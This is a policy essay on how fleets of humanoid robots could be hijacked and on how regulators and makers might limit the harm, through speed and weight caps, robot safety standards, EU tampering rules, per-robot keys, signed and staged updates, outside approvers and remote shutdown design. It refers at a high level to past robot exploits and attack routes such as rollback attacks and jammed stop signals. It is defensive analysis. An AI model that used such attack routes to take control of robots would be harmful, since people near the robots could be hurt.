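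Tesla has published no weight or speed for the newest version of Optimus. Basenor's *Tesla Optimus V3 Reveal Set for Late July* (2026), a shop's blog post and a weak source, reported that Tesla was deliberately withholding them. Humanoid.Guide's *OPTIMUS GEN 3*, an online directory entry, lists 52 kg and 10 km/h. If these unofficial figures are right, the robot is 9% lighter than the one Musk announced but has 43% more kinetic energy at full speed, about 200 J instead of 140 J. A fit adult could still outrun it. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that parts of the design are still changing. Tesla therefore still has time to choose its limits.

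Other makers' robots vary widely in weight and speed. Figure has advertised its Figure 02 at 70 kg with a walking speed of 1.2 m/s, but that doesn't limit how fast the robot can move its arms, which are the subject of Gruendel's lawsuit. Boston Dynamics' factory humanoid, Atlas, weighs about 90 kg. 1X's NEO weighs a third as much but can run at 6.2 m/s, and Unitree's small G1 reaches about 4 m/s. Tiangong Ultra, from a Beijing research centre, won a 100-metre race in 2026 in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 m/s and almost a second faster than the human world record, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

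Makers mostly present low weight, padding and gentle movement as protection against accidents. Musk's promise comes closest to a defence against hijacking, because someone running from a robot can't assume it still obeys its owner. Fortune (2021) took the remark as an answer to jokes about Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. A limit that really was mechanical would still apply if a hacker took control, though Musk was not talking about hackers.

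### What the robot standards require

A standard is a set of technical requirements that experts have agreed on. Makers usually follow one by choice, though a law, a contract or an insurer can make it compulsory. IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without power, which excludes most humanoids.

ISO 10218, for factory robots, is the most complete standard. The Robot Report explained that the 2025 edition took nearly eight years to write and absorbed ISO/TS 15066. Its limits for contact with people are therefore on force and pressure, and the installer has to work out a safe speed. OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards* lists cybersecurity measures among the additions, so the standard also covers deliberate attack to some extent. It doesn't bind anyone by itself, and it isn't meant for robots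 in homes or shops.

ISO 13482 covers robots in those places. The 2014 edition was still in use in June 2026, when ISO listed its replacement as a final draft in the approval phase, the last stage before publication. The replacement covers both personal and commercial service robots, and bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people. It also adds material on functional safety, which means making sure that protective functions still work when a part fails. Functional safety in this sense does not cover sabotage of those functions.

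The 2014 edition excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h from its scope, but it doesn't cap their speed. NEO's top running speed is about 22 km/h, so a maker could avoid the standard by building a faster robot. Compliance with either edition is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The draft ISO 25785-1 is the first international safety standard written for actively balanced robots. In June 2026 it was at ISO's committee stage, where national experts comment on the text, so any numbers in it could still change. Novanta, a parts supplier with a seat in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to publication in mid-2028. The draft covers intended use and misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, which in safety engineering usually means a worker's mistake or shortcut, not an attack.

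It also applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover AgiBot's humanoids in theme parks or NEO in a kitchen. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, so it would not cover a humanoid that a person steers from a distance, although remote control is one of the main ways to hijack a robot.

#### China's half metre per second

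China has gone further by including a maximum speed in a humanoid standard. Its market regulator has approved six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, according to CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). Beijing Daily reports that the part on movement recommends a maximum of 0.5 m/s near people, about half strolling pace. The standards are voluntary, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), although Beijing Daily calls the speed limit a red line.

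At half a metre per second, a cautious speed by most measures, a humanoid weighing 66 kg (the average Prather and Keller gave) would have about 8 J of kinetic energy. If its whole weight hit an adult's chest, it would transfer about 3 J. That is roughly twice ISO's pain limit, but very unlikely to cause serious injury unless the person fell.

The same standards set minimum abilities. On flat ground, an unloaded humanoid should be able to walk steadily at 1 m/s or more, and one built for heavy work should be able to move at least 15 kg. A robot that meets the walking requirement can go at least twice as fast as the speed recommended near people. The lower speed must therefore be a software limit, which applies only while the robot's sensors detect someone and its program responds. E Lei, who leads standards work at the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, told Beijing Daily that the performance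 figures were minimums, not upper limits. The six standards cover overall design, perception, decision-making, movement, handling of objects and simulated testing. Protection against attack isn't among these subjects.

Binding rules may follow. On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry put forward plans for nine mandatory standards and invited public comment from 3 to 9 December, according to 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) lists mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design among the nine. The plans are proposals to write standards, so they contain no agreed limits yet. The ethics proposal would give each robot a unique code that nobody can alter, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. Such a code could help the authorities trace a hijacked robot or check that a maker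 had recalled it, but it would not limit the robot's speed.

The mechanical safety standard could matter most, because Chinese companies ship nearly all the world's humanoids. If it capped weight or motor strength, makers might build the same lighter or weaker robot for every market, though they wouldn't have to, because Chinese law lets the contract set the technical requirements for exported goods. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry wants those standards by 2028, so much of the detail is still undecided.

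Research has also focused more on accidents than on attacks. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity or standards. Committees therefore have less research to draw on when writing rules to deal with hijacked humanoids than when writing rules to prevent accidents.

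### Machines that already have legal caps

Lawmakers already cap weight and speed for several other machines. The European Union sorts small drones into classes, and a maker can sell a drone in a class only if it meets that class's limits. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the weight and speed of small commercial drones, states set rules for delivery robots on pavements, and federal vehicle rules define a class of slow cars.

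The table gives the highest kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed) that each pair of speed and weight limits allows. The weight limits for delivery robots exclude cargo, so a loaded robot can have more kinetic energy than the table shows.

| Rule | Weight limit | Speed limit | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU drone, class C0 | 0.25 kg | 19 m/s | 45 J |
| EU drone, class C1 | 0.9 kg | 19 m/s | 160 J |
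| EU drone, class C2, in low-speed mode | 4 kg | 3 m/s | 18 J |
| US small drone | 25 kg | 45 m/s | 25,000 J |
| Pavement robot, Washington State | 54 kg | 2.7 m/s | 200 J |
| Pavement robot, Pennsylvania | 250 kg | 5.4 m/s | 3,600 J |
| US low-speed vehicle | 1,360 kg | 11 m/s | 85,000 J |
| Humanoid near people, China (voluntary) | none; 66 kg assumed | 0.5 m/s | 8 J |

The highest legal cap allows almost 5,000 times as much kinetic energy as the lowest. Much of the difference comes from how each rule keeps the machine away from people. A US drone may weigh 25 kg because its pilot needs a certificate and normally may not fly it over people. Low-speed vehicles stay on the road, usually on streets with low speed limits, where drivers have long accepted much heavier vehicles. A pavement robot travels among children and people in wheelchairs, so most states allow it far less energy.

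Business interests also shaped the weight limits. Virginia passed the first state law on pavement robots in 2017, with a limit of 50 pounds (23 kg) before cargo. Starship Technologies, whose robots were light enough to qualify, had helped legislators draft the law. Three years later Pennsylvania allowed 550 pounds (250 kg), enough for much bigger machines.

A hijacker would ignore the rules on certificates, distance from crowds and choice of street, so the danger to people would depend on the machine's energy, shown in the table. The table may understate that energy if the speed limit is set in software. For example, a European pilot may fly a C2 drone as close as five metres to a bystander in low-speed mode, but must otherwise stay at least 30 metres away. If an attacker switched that mode off and flew the 4 kg drone at 20 m/s, its energy would rise from 18 J to 800 J.

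For flights over people, the FAA uses a better measure, based on the energy a person absorbs in a collision. A drone in its second category must not injure someone more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 J). For the third category, which may not fly over open-air crowds, the limit is 25 foot-pounds (34 J). A maker can meet these limits by making the drone lighter or slower, or by giving it a frame that crumples. The EU offers a similar option for class C1, in which a drone may exceed 0.9 kg if it would transfer less than 80 J to a person's head at terminal velocity.

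At full walking speed, the robot that Musk announced in 2021 would transfer about 58 J to someone's chest and fail both of the FAA's drone tests. The comparison isn't exact, since a falling drone is more likely to hit the head and a walking robot can also knock someone over. But regulators have already judged this to be too much energy for machines flying over the public, and no equivalent test applies to a humanoid in a shop.

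### Tampering under EU product law

Two EU laws deal with attacks on safety functions directly. They will bind companies from any country that sell in Europe.

The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to protect the software and data that keep a machine safe against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also record evidence of any intervention in that software, whether or not the person had permission. Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by third parties that could create a hazard, and connecting another device must not make the machine dangerous. If Universal Robots launched its old factory arms under these rules, it would be hard to show that they comply, because IOActive demonstrated that their safety settings could be altered.

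The regulation sets no top speed or weight, and it lets the maker choose between a physical limit and well-protected software. It also refers to third parties, a term that does not fit a maker's own chief executive well. The regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's electrical safety rules, so authorities may have to decide whether a home humanoid is a machine, like a robot mower, or an appliance, like a vacuum cleaner.

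The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers almost any product with software and a data connection, so it should cover home robots. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to control access to their products, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and fix new flaws without delay during a support period that is normally at least five years. SharkNinja took 20 weeks to close the gap in its vacuum cleaners' server, a delay that would be hard to justify under these rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act won't cover robotaxis because it excludes type-approved road vehicles, which have their own cybersecurity rules.

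The act's reporting rule already applies. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. The rule also covers products sold before the act. A warning within a day would help somewhat against a worm that hides for weeks, but it would come too late to stop an attack that is over in a minute.

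The act also requires makers to protect a product's programs and commands from changes that its user hasn't authorised. Read literally, this requirement covers a hostile update from the maker as well as one from a thief. However, the maker designs this protection and holds the signing key. The act also makes automatic security updates the default where they are appropriate. Users can opt out, but the maker can normally still send updates to the whole fleet.

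### Should lawmakers cap all humanoids?

Weight is about the easiest safety property to check. A customs officer can weigh a robot once, while experts can take months to check its software and have to start again after an update. Speed is also easy to measure, but a test with the maker's software shows only how fast the robot normally moves. To find the physical limit, inspectors should give testers root access and see how fast they can make the robot run and swing its arms.

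A speed cap makes robots less useful, and how much less depends on the cap. Suppose a hospital robot covers 10 km of corridor a day. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, it spends two hours walking. At China's recommended 0.5 m/s, it spends more than five and a half, which is longer than NEO can run on one charge. The FAA's stricter threshold of 15 J would allow a 57 kg robot to walk into someone's chest at 1.1 m/s, and at that speed the trips take two and a half hours. Most indoor work could tolerate the extra half-hour, but a general cap would need exemptions for rescue and some outdoor jobs that could not.

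The same threshold would allow about 1.3 m/s for a 30 kg robot and 1.0 m/s for a 90 kg one, so a cap on energy gives makers little incentive to cut weight. Reducing the harm from falls and from robots lying on top of people would also require a separate weight limit. The energy threshold would limit a hand with an effective mass of 3 kg to about 3.3 m/s, well below the 8 m/s that NEO's hands can reach.

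Makers compete on speed, so a company that accepted a speed cap on its own might lose customers to one that didn't. A law capping the speed of all robots sold in a country avoids this problem there because it also applies to imports. The United States already blocks new foreign models, so American makers under a cap would not lose domestic sales to faster Chinese robots, though they could still lose sales abroad. Governments that see humanoids as a strategic industry may also refuse to slow their own companies if a rival country doesn't do the same, and China now celebrates the fastest robots at its humanoid games.

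Drones offer some evidence that makers adapt to weight limits rather than leave the market. DJI built its Mini drones to weigh 249 g, just below the 250 g at which the US requires hobbyists to register. Japan's threshold was then 200 g, so DJI sold a 199 g version there with a smaller battery. DJI later offered a bigger battery that takes some Minis over 250 g, which shows how easily a drone designed to stay under a limit can exceed it.

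A speed cap is easier to evade when it is set in software. Since 2019 Tesla has sold some Model 3 owners faster acceleration as an over-the-air update, which works because the cars leave the factory with more power than their owners can use. A robot maker could do the same by certifying a slow humanoid with strong motors and selling the extra speed later. A cap that applied only to a robot's speed when sold would therefore encourage makers to build in extra speed that a hijacker could unlock.

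Owners might also modify their robots, and inspectors could not catch them all. This matters less here than for most safety rules. One owner's faster humanoid endangers the people nearby, but a fleet takeover needs thousands of robots with the same hidden ability, and only a handful of companies build that many. Inspectors could check these companies' robots by buying a few of each model from shops, then weighing and testing them.

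A cap on new sales does little about robots that people already own. Chinese factories produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and Global Times reports an official forecast of more than 100,000 for the whole year. Both figures are far below the million a year that Tesla's new line is meant to reach. Homes are a good place to start, because children and sleeping people there can't get out of the way, and few household jobs need a robot that weighs 90 kg or runs. Lawmakers could set looser limits for factories that exclude the public, provided makers don't later move the same heavy robots into shops and care homes.

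## How can one command be kept from reaching many robots?

A cap on speed or weight reduces the harm each robot can do, but not the number of robots an attacker can command. That number depends on what the robots share, such as a key, a server, an update system or a boss. Makers and regulators can reduce how many robots share most of these, but doing so costs money, reduces convenience or slows repairs.

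### Separate keys and ownership checks

If every robot has its own key, an attacker who takes one apart can impersonate only that robot. UniPwn could infect several Unitree models because they all had the same key. To avoid this, the factory can have each robot generate a secret key inside a protected chip and record the matching public key on the maker's server. The maker pays for the chip and an extra production step, and has to register a new key whenever a technician replaces the main computer. The chips can also have flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic's models recently found one in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design, and it has since been repaired.

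A cheaper method is for each robot to share a secret key with the server. Uptane's *Best practices*, guidance for a framework that secures car updates, warns that the server then needs online access to the keys, which gives attackers more to target. Someone who broke into the server might get every robot's key at once, in which case giving each robot its own key would have helped little.

Public keys avoid this but need more computing power. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) gives the example of a car with 100 small computers that each sign a report on their software, so the server has to check 100 signatures every time the car connects. If 100,000 such cars each connect once, the server has to check ten million signatures. One processor core can check very roughly 10,000 a second and would finish in about 17 minutes, so servers should be able to handle the load. Signing is probably harder for the small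 computers in the car than checking is for the server.

Separate keys also aren't enough, since Shark's vacuum cleaners each had their own certificate and that didn't protect them. The server also has to check every command against a record of who owns which robot. This check costs little to build, but the record has to be kept up to date because people sell, rent and share robots. If nobody updates it after a sale, the previous owner can still command the robot in the buyer's home.

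Someone who controls the server can get past an ownership check there by changing the record of who owns each robot. Robots would be better protected if they checked commands themselves. The owner would pair a phone by pressing a button on the robot, and the phone would then sign each command with a key that the maker never holds. An intruder on the server could block commands but not forge them. An owner who lost the phone would have to go to the robot to pair a new one, and the maker's remote operators would need the owner's permission to help. The maker could still remove the check with an update.

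### Working without the maker's servers

A robot that takes orders only from a controller in the same building can't receive commands from its maker's servers. An attacker who took over the controller at a hospital with 50 such robots could still command all of them, but would have to start again at the next hospital. The hospital's own staff would have to look after the controller, and the robots couldn't use a large AI model on a remote server. A local controller also doesn't stop a worm that spreads by radio.

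Vermeer and colleagues suggest a related rule that would let mobile robots, driverless cars and drones receive wireless signals only from authorised sources. They would allow an encrypted channel to an authorised human controller, and a connection for passengers that is kept separate from the car's own systems. But if the maker runs the controller's channel for all its robots, the fleet still has a single point of control.

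Buyers also need to check that a robot in local mode stays offline. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future found that Unitree's G1 sent sensor and status data to an outside server every five minutes without the operator's knowledge, as Md Nur reported in *How one breached AI robot can disrupt an entire fleet*. A firewall that blocks the robot's internet traffic gives more assurance than a setting in its app.

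### Who has to approve an update

A hostile update can remove any of these protections, so the update system needs the strongest defences. Uptane, which *zk-ScalHard* calls the car industry's current standard, is a useful model. A humanoid is built much like a car, with a main computer and many smaller ones that control its motors.

Earlier update systems forced carmakers to choose between flexibility and resistance to break-ins, according to *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017). With signing keys on an online server, a carmaker could choose software for each car on demand, but an intruder could use the keys too. Keys kept offline were safer but slower to use. Uptane uses both kinds. Offline keys sign a list of every genuine update, and a separate service called the director uses online keys to choose an update for each car. The car installs an update only if the director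 chose it and it is on the list, so an intruder who controls the director can choose only from genuine updates.

A genuine update can still be dangerous if it is old and has a known flaw. Deliberately installing such an update is called a rollback attack, and *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) reported that researchers had found Uptane vulnerable to it. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) cites a later mathematical proof of Uptane 2.0's security. Such proofs assume the encryption is unbreakable and check whether an attacker could misuse the exchange of messages. They don't cover programming mistakes in a particular product or an authorised person signing something harmful.

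Uptane also provides a way to replace stolen keys, and it can require several signatures before a car accepts a file. *ASSURED* (2018) explains that the smaller computers in the car check each update again after the main computer forwards it. In a humanoid, the same check would keep a hijacked main computer from loading firmware that lacks speed caps into the motor controllers. Each controller would need enough memory and processing power to check signatures, which would add to the cost of every joint.

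#### Why two colleagues aren't independent

Suppose that an attacker has a 2% chance of subverting any one approver by bribery, threats or hacking. If two independent approvers must both sign, the attacker's chance falls to

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

The multiplication is valid only if subverting one approver makes it no easier to subvert the other. Colleagues usually don't meet this condition, because the same chief executive can give both orders, the same stolen administrator password may open both their accounts, and each may trust the other's review instead of reading the code.

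Suppose half of each person's 2% risk comes from a shared cause, such as an order that everybody in the firm would obey. That cause then has a 1% chance of making all the colleagues fail at once, however many there are.

| Who must approve | Chance that all are subverted |
|---|---|
| One employee | 2% |
| Two independent approvers | 0.04% |
| Two colleagues | 1.01% |
| Three colleagues | 1.00% |
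| Two colleagues and an independent outsider | 0.02% |

Requiring a third colleague's signature makes almost no difference, but requiring an outsider's cuts the risk about fiftyfold. The outsider could be a testing laboratory, an insurer or a group of large customers, preferably in another country if the threat is the maker's own government. The robots themselves have to check for the outsider's signature, because if only the maker's internal software enforces the rule, the chief executive can have it switched off.

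An outsider needs access to code that the maker would rather keep secret, and enough skill to understand it. The outsider could also delay an urgent repair or go out of business, leaving robots that nobody can update. Accepting signatures from any two of three independent approvers lets updates continue when one approver is slow or has closed. But it also gives an attacker three pairs to subvert instead of one, which raises the risk from 0.04% to about 0.12%.

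### How fast an update should spread

Suppose a maker with 100,000 robots releases each update to 1% of them and watches those for a day before sending it to the rest. If a malicious update makes the robots misbehave that day, it will have reached only 1,000 of them, and the maker can withhold it from the other 99,000. Releasing updates in stages also catches honest mistakes, which are much more common, so makers have a commercial reason to do it.

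Trying an update on 1,000 robots first won't catch hidden code that waits for a set date, because those robots behave normally and the rest install the same software the next day. Someone has to inspect the code to find it. A chief executive, or an intruder who controls the release system, could also skip the trial. To prevent that, each robot could refuse an update until a waiting period had passed, with the length depending on its serial number. The robot would need a clock that the maker can't change.

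Waiting leaves known flaws open. Suppose that attackers are already exploiting a flaw and hijack 0.5% of the unrepaired robots each day. A day's wait then lets them hijack about 495 of the 99,000 robots. If the update is malicious and the watchers notice, the wait saves all 99,000. On average, waiting therefore saves more robots than it loses only if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the update is malicious and the watchers would catch it. For an honest maker with well-protected keys, the chance should be much lower, so a repair for a flaw under attack should go out quickly. If nobody is exploiting the flaw, a day's wait adds little risk.

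Losing 99,000 robots at once could be much worse than losing the same number over many separate incidents, and the average doesn't account for this. A regulator worried about a catastrophe could reasonably insist on the wait even when it means losing more robots on average.

Attackers would also label their own updates urgent, so a maker could require more signatures for fast updates than for slow ones and have the robots reject any fast update that raises a speed or force limit. Repairs to a server, like the one SharkNinja needed, don't change the robots' software, so they don't have to wait for a staged release.

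Operators have their own reasons to delay updates. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET told Md Nur that where safety is at stake, patches usually have to be "planned, staged and verified". A robot may move or communicate differently after an update, and may need new safety checks before it goes back to work. Janosik advises buyers to settle in advance how long the maker will supply security updates and whether buyers can undo one. The ability to undo a bad update is useful, but a rollback attack uses the same ability, so robots should return only to older versions without known security flaws.

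#### Updates through a wire

Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots receive new software only while at rest and connected by wire to an authorised charging station. An attacker then couldn't load a false update by radio, and no robot would change its software in the middle of a task. Robots have to charge regularly, so they would still get urgent software fixes.

The wire gives less protection against someone who controls the maker's update system. If every station fetches updates over the internet, a malicious update could still reach the whole fleet within about a day, assuming the robots charge daily. The station would slow it down only if it held each update until somebody on site approved it. A depot manager might check the update properly, but most householders would probably approve it without reading anything. An infected station could also attack every robot that docks there,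 so the robots would still have to check signatures.

### What the NSA's encryption warning means for signatures

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It cited recent discoveries by AI companies as well as the older worry about quantum computers.

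The warning does apply to software signatures. The NSA singles out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components where a device's software checks begin. Their algorithms may be hard to change once the device is in use, so a buyer who chooses badly may later have to replace the hardware.

Every robot carries a public key, and the matching signing key stays secret only if nobody can work it out from that public key in a practical amount of time. Anyone who could do this could sign updates without stealing a key or subverting anyone. Keeping the signing key offline would not prevent this. Requiring two otherwise independent approvers would not prevent it either if both used the same vulnerable algorithm, because the attacker could work out both keys.

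There is no public evidence that anyone can do this to a robot now. ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies that deal with cybersecurity, jointly said the same day that the advances do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed finding weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but neither named the affected algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA tells operators in its guidance to remove several unapproved methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. The NSA doesn't say in the guidance that anyone has broken them.

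Household robots last for years, so their makers face the same problem, although the NSA was not addressing them. A US executive order from June 2026 sets a 2031 deadline for moving signatures on the most important systems to the new methods, according to Matishak and Martin. Many robots sold today will still be working then. UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition* names ML-DSA-87 as the signature method on the NSA's list. Its signatures take up about 4,600 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current type, and could burden a small motor controller.

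The new methods may also need replacing. Days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems, and the NSA left its recommended standards unchanged. The NSA advises buyers to choose equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to run future algorithms. That seems wiser than relying on one method for a robot's whole life.

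This advice conflicts with storing safety checks in memory that nobody can alter. An attacker can't replace a key stored there, but the maker can't replace it either if the algorithm fails. The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that owners can't repair immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. For a robot, that would mean running it locally behind a firewall.

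### Limits on where robots work and how many

A maker could divide 100,000 robots into 20 groups of 5,000, each with its own servers, signing key and staff. Someone who stole one key could then command at most 5,000 robots. The maker would have to run 20 systems instead of one, and would be tempted to save money by letting the same few engineers manage all of them. Anyone who subverted those engineers could command the whole fleet.

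Regulators could also cap the number of robots at a site or under one operator. A cap per site limits how many robots the people there have to deal with at once. Ten staff on duty at a care home could probably switch off five robots by hand, but not 50. A cap per operator should count all the robots that one set of servers or keys can reach. If it applied to company names instead, a large firm could easily evade it by creating subsidiaries that all use the same servers.

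Buying from several makers limits how many robots one rogue maker can control, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. If each maker has a 2% chance a year of losing control of its whole fleet, a city that buys every robot from one maker has a 2% chance a year of losing them all. If the city buys equally from three independent makers, the chance that at least one loses control rises to 5.9%, but the chance that all three do in the same year falls to 0.0008%. The average loss is 2% of the city's robots a year either way. Mixing suppliers is worthwhile if losing all the robots would be more than three times as bad as losing a third, as it could be for a hospital that can manage with two-thirds of its robots but can't manage without any. Mixing suppliers also requires more spare parts and training, and a small third supplier may have worse security than the other two.

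According to Md Nur, a test area in Singapore's Punggol Digital District will let several operators run delivery, cleaning and security robots in public. It may soon provide some practical experience of dividing control among operators. But if they all bought from one maker, a single command sent through that maker could still reach all their robots.

#### Keep-out areas and operating zones

Vermeer and colleagues suggest keep-out areas around especially vulnerable places and groups of people. Radio transmitters would signal robots to stay away from an oil refinery, for example, and every mobile robot would have to carry a receiver. If the robot's main computer handles the signal, a hijacker can make the robot ignore it. A separate receiver that can cut power to the motors would be harder to defeat, but an attacker could trigger it with a false transmitter to stop robots or force them off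 a street.

They would also require robots to broadcast their location and status, so that people nearby could tell whether an approaching robot was harmless. Here too, a hijacked robot could broadcast false information unless a separate component sent the signal. Strangers could also use the broadcasts to find out which homes had robots.

Walls and locked doors confine a robot whatever software it runs. The EU's Machinery Regulation will require autonomous mobile machines to stay within a defined working area, and a physical border is one way to mark it, according to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm machinery association CEMA. Fixed areas suit mowers and warehouse robots but are much less practical for a delivery robot that has to cross a city or a humanoid that can open doors.

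### Specialised machines and RAND's doubts about bans

Least functionality is the principle that a machine should have only the abilities its task requires. Vermeer and colleagues take it from cybersecurity and apply it to a robot's body as well as its software. A robot that doesn't need to handle objects shouldn't have hands, and any robot's speed and motor strength should match its work. Robots also shouldn't have sensors, joints or computing power they don't need. Regulators would ask makers to justify each added ability.

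For this reason, they prefer specialised robots to general ones. A hijacked vacuum cleaner, for example, can't pick up a knife. But a family might need several specialised robots to replace one humanoid, and each would have its own app and possibly its own flaws. Makers also hope that one general design, sold in very large numbers, will be cheaper than many specialised ones.

Vermeer and colleagues argue that limiting a robot's onboard computer so that it can't run a large AI model makes the robot less useful to an attacker with advanced AI. But if the robot's job requires such a model, the maker will probably run the model on a remote server, and thousands of robots will then take their instructions from one place. A better rule would limit the robot to jobs that a small onboard model can handle.

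They also list possible bans. One would stop artificial general intelligence from running a robot's control system, or from writing or downloading one without direct human authorisation. Others would stop civilian robots from carrying weapons and outlaw fully autonomous operations that make and deliver hazardous materials. Simple robots would face few rules in ordinary homes and offices, but governments would keep even these out of places such as military command centres.

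Vermeer and colleagues see few, if any, broad bans that would reduce the danger without hurting the economy, because the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous when hijacked. Governments and companies would first have to agree that a ban was necessary. Some makers might then break it deliberately, while others might follow its wording but defeat its purpose. Inspectors would struggle to check so many robots.

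A ban on artificial general intelligence would be especially hard to enforce, because experts don't agree on which systems qualify and an over-the-air update could install one after the inspection. Bans on weapons, hands or excess motor strength are easier to check, because an inspector can see or measure these features. RAND's strongest argument for starting early is that designs are much easier to change now than they will be once millions of robots are in use.

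### Who should be able to shut a fleet down?

A remote shutdown can end a hijacking in thousands of places where nobody is close enough to press a stop button. But it is also a single command that reaches many robots, so whoever holds it can disable the fleet by mistake, for ransom or in a war. A hijacker may also be able to block it. The Vision 60, the four-legged military robot, had both problems. An attacker could shut out the operator, and anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi could trigger its emergency stop, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported.

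The damage someone could do with a stolen shutdown key depends on whether the key can only stop robots or can also steer them. Vermeer and colleagues propose an encrypted link through which authorised people could guide a faulty or hijacked robot away from danger, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. A pilot can refuse an instruction that would cause a crash, but a robot might obey it. If one key opened the link to a whole fleet, a thief who stole it could take control of all the robots. With a key that only stops robots, the thief couldn't send them after anyone, though a sudden halt could still hurt people nearby.

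EU rules let a human supervisor stop an autonomous mobile machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position, according to CEMA. Restarting needs particular care because someone beside the machine may have stopped it for a good reason. A safer design lets people stop a robot from anywhere but restart it only on site. But after a false alarm, the operator of a large fleet would have to send staff to every machine.

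RAND's proposal for safe shutdown ranks the robot's priorities: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go to a safe place and wait for repair. This suits a robot with a broken sensor better than a hijacked one, because it relies on the main computer to navigate, and a hijacker may control that computer. To stop a hijacked robot, a separate safety controller has to receive the shutdown command and cut the power if the robot doesn't comply.

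A hijacker could jam the stop signal before it reaches even a separate controller. To deal with this, the maker can have the controller stop the robot unless it receives a fresh, signed permission at regular intervals, so that blocking the signal stops the robot once the last permission expires. If permission lasts 24 hours, a hijacker who cuts the link at a random moment still has an average of 12 hours. If it lasts one minute, the average is 30 seconds, but any network failure longer than a minute will halt the fleet, much as a lost connection stopped Baidu's taxis in Wuhan. An interval of an hour might suit a delivery robot that can wait harmlessly on the pavement. A robot that lifts patients would need a way to finish the lift before stopping.

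Dividing the authority to stop robots reduces the damage from misuse. Owners could stop their own robots, and one engineer on duty could stop a single group of 5,000 without asking anyone, but stopping all 100,000 would need a second approver outside the company. The second approval might take several minutes, and a prepared attack could finish in that time. If the maker's chief executive is the hijacker, the outsider needs to be able to stop the fleet without the company's consent. A regulator could hold that power, but if it held the shutdown keys for every make, someone who broke into its systems could stop all the robots in the country. Separate keys for each make and region, kept offline in different offices, would reduce that danger but slow the response.
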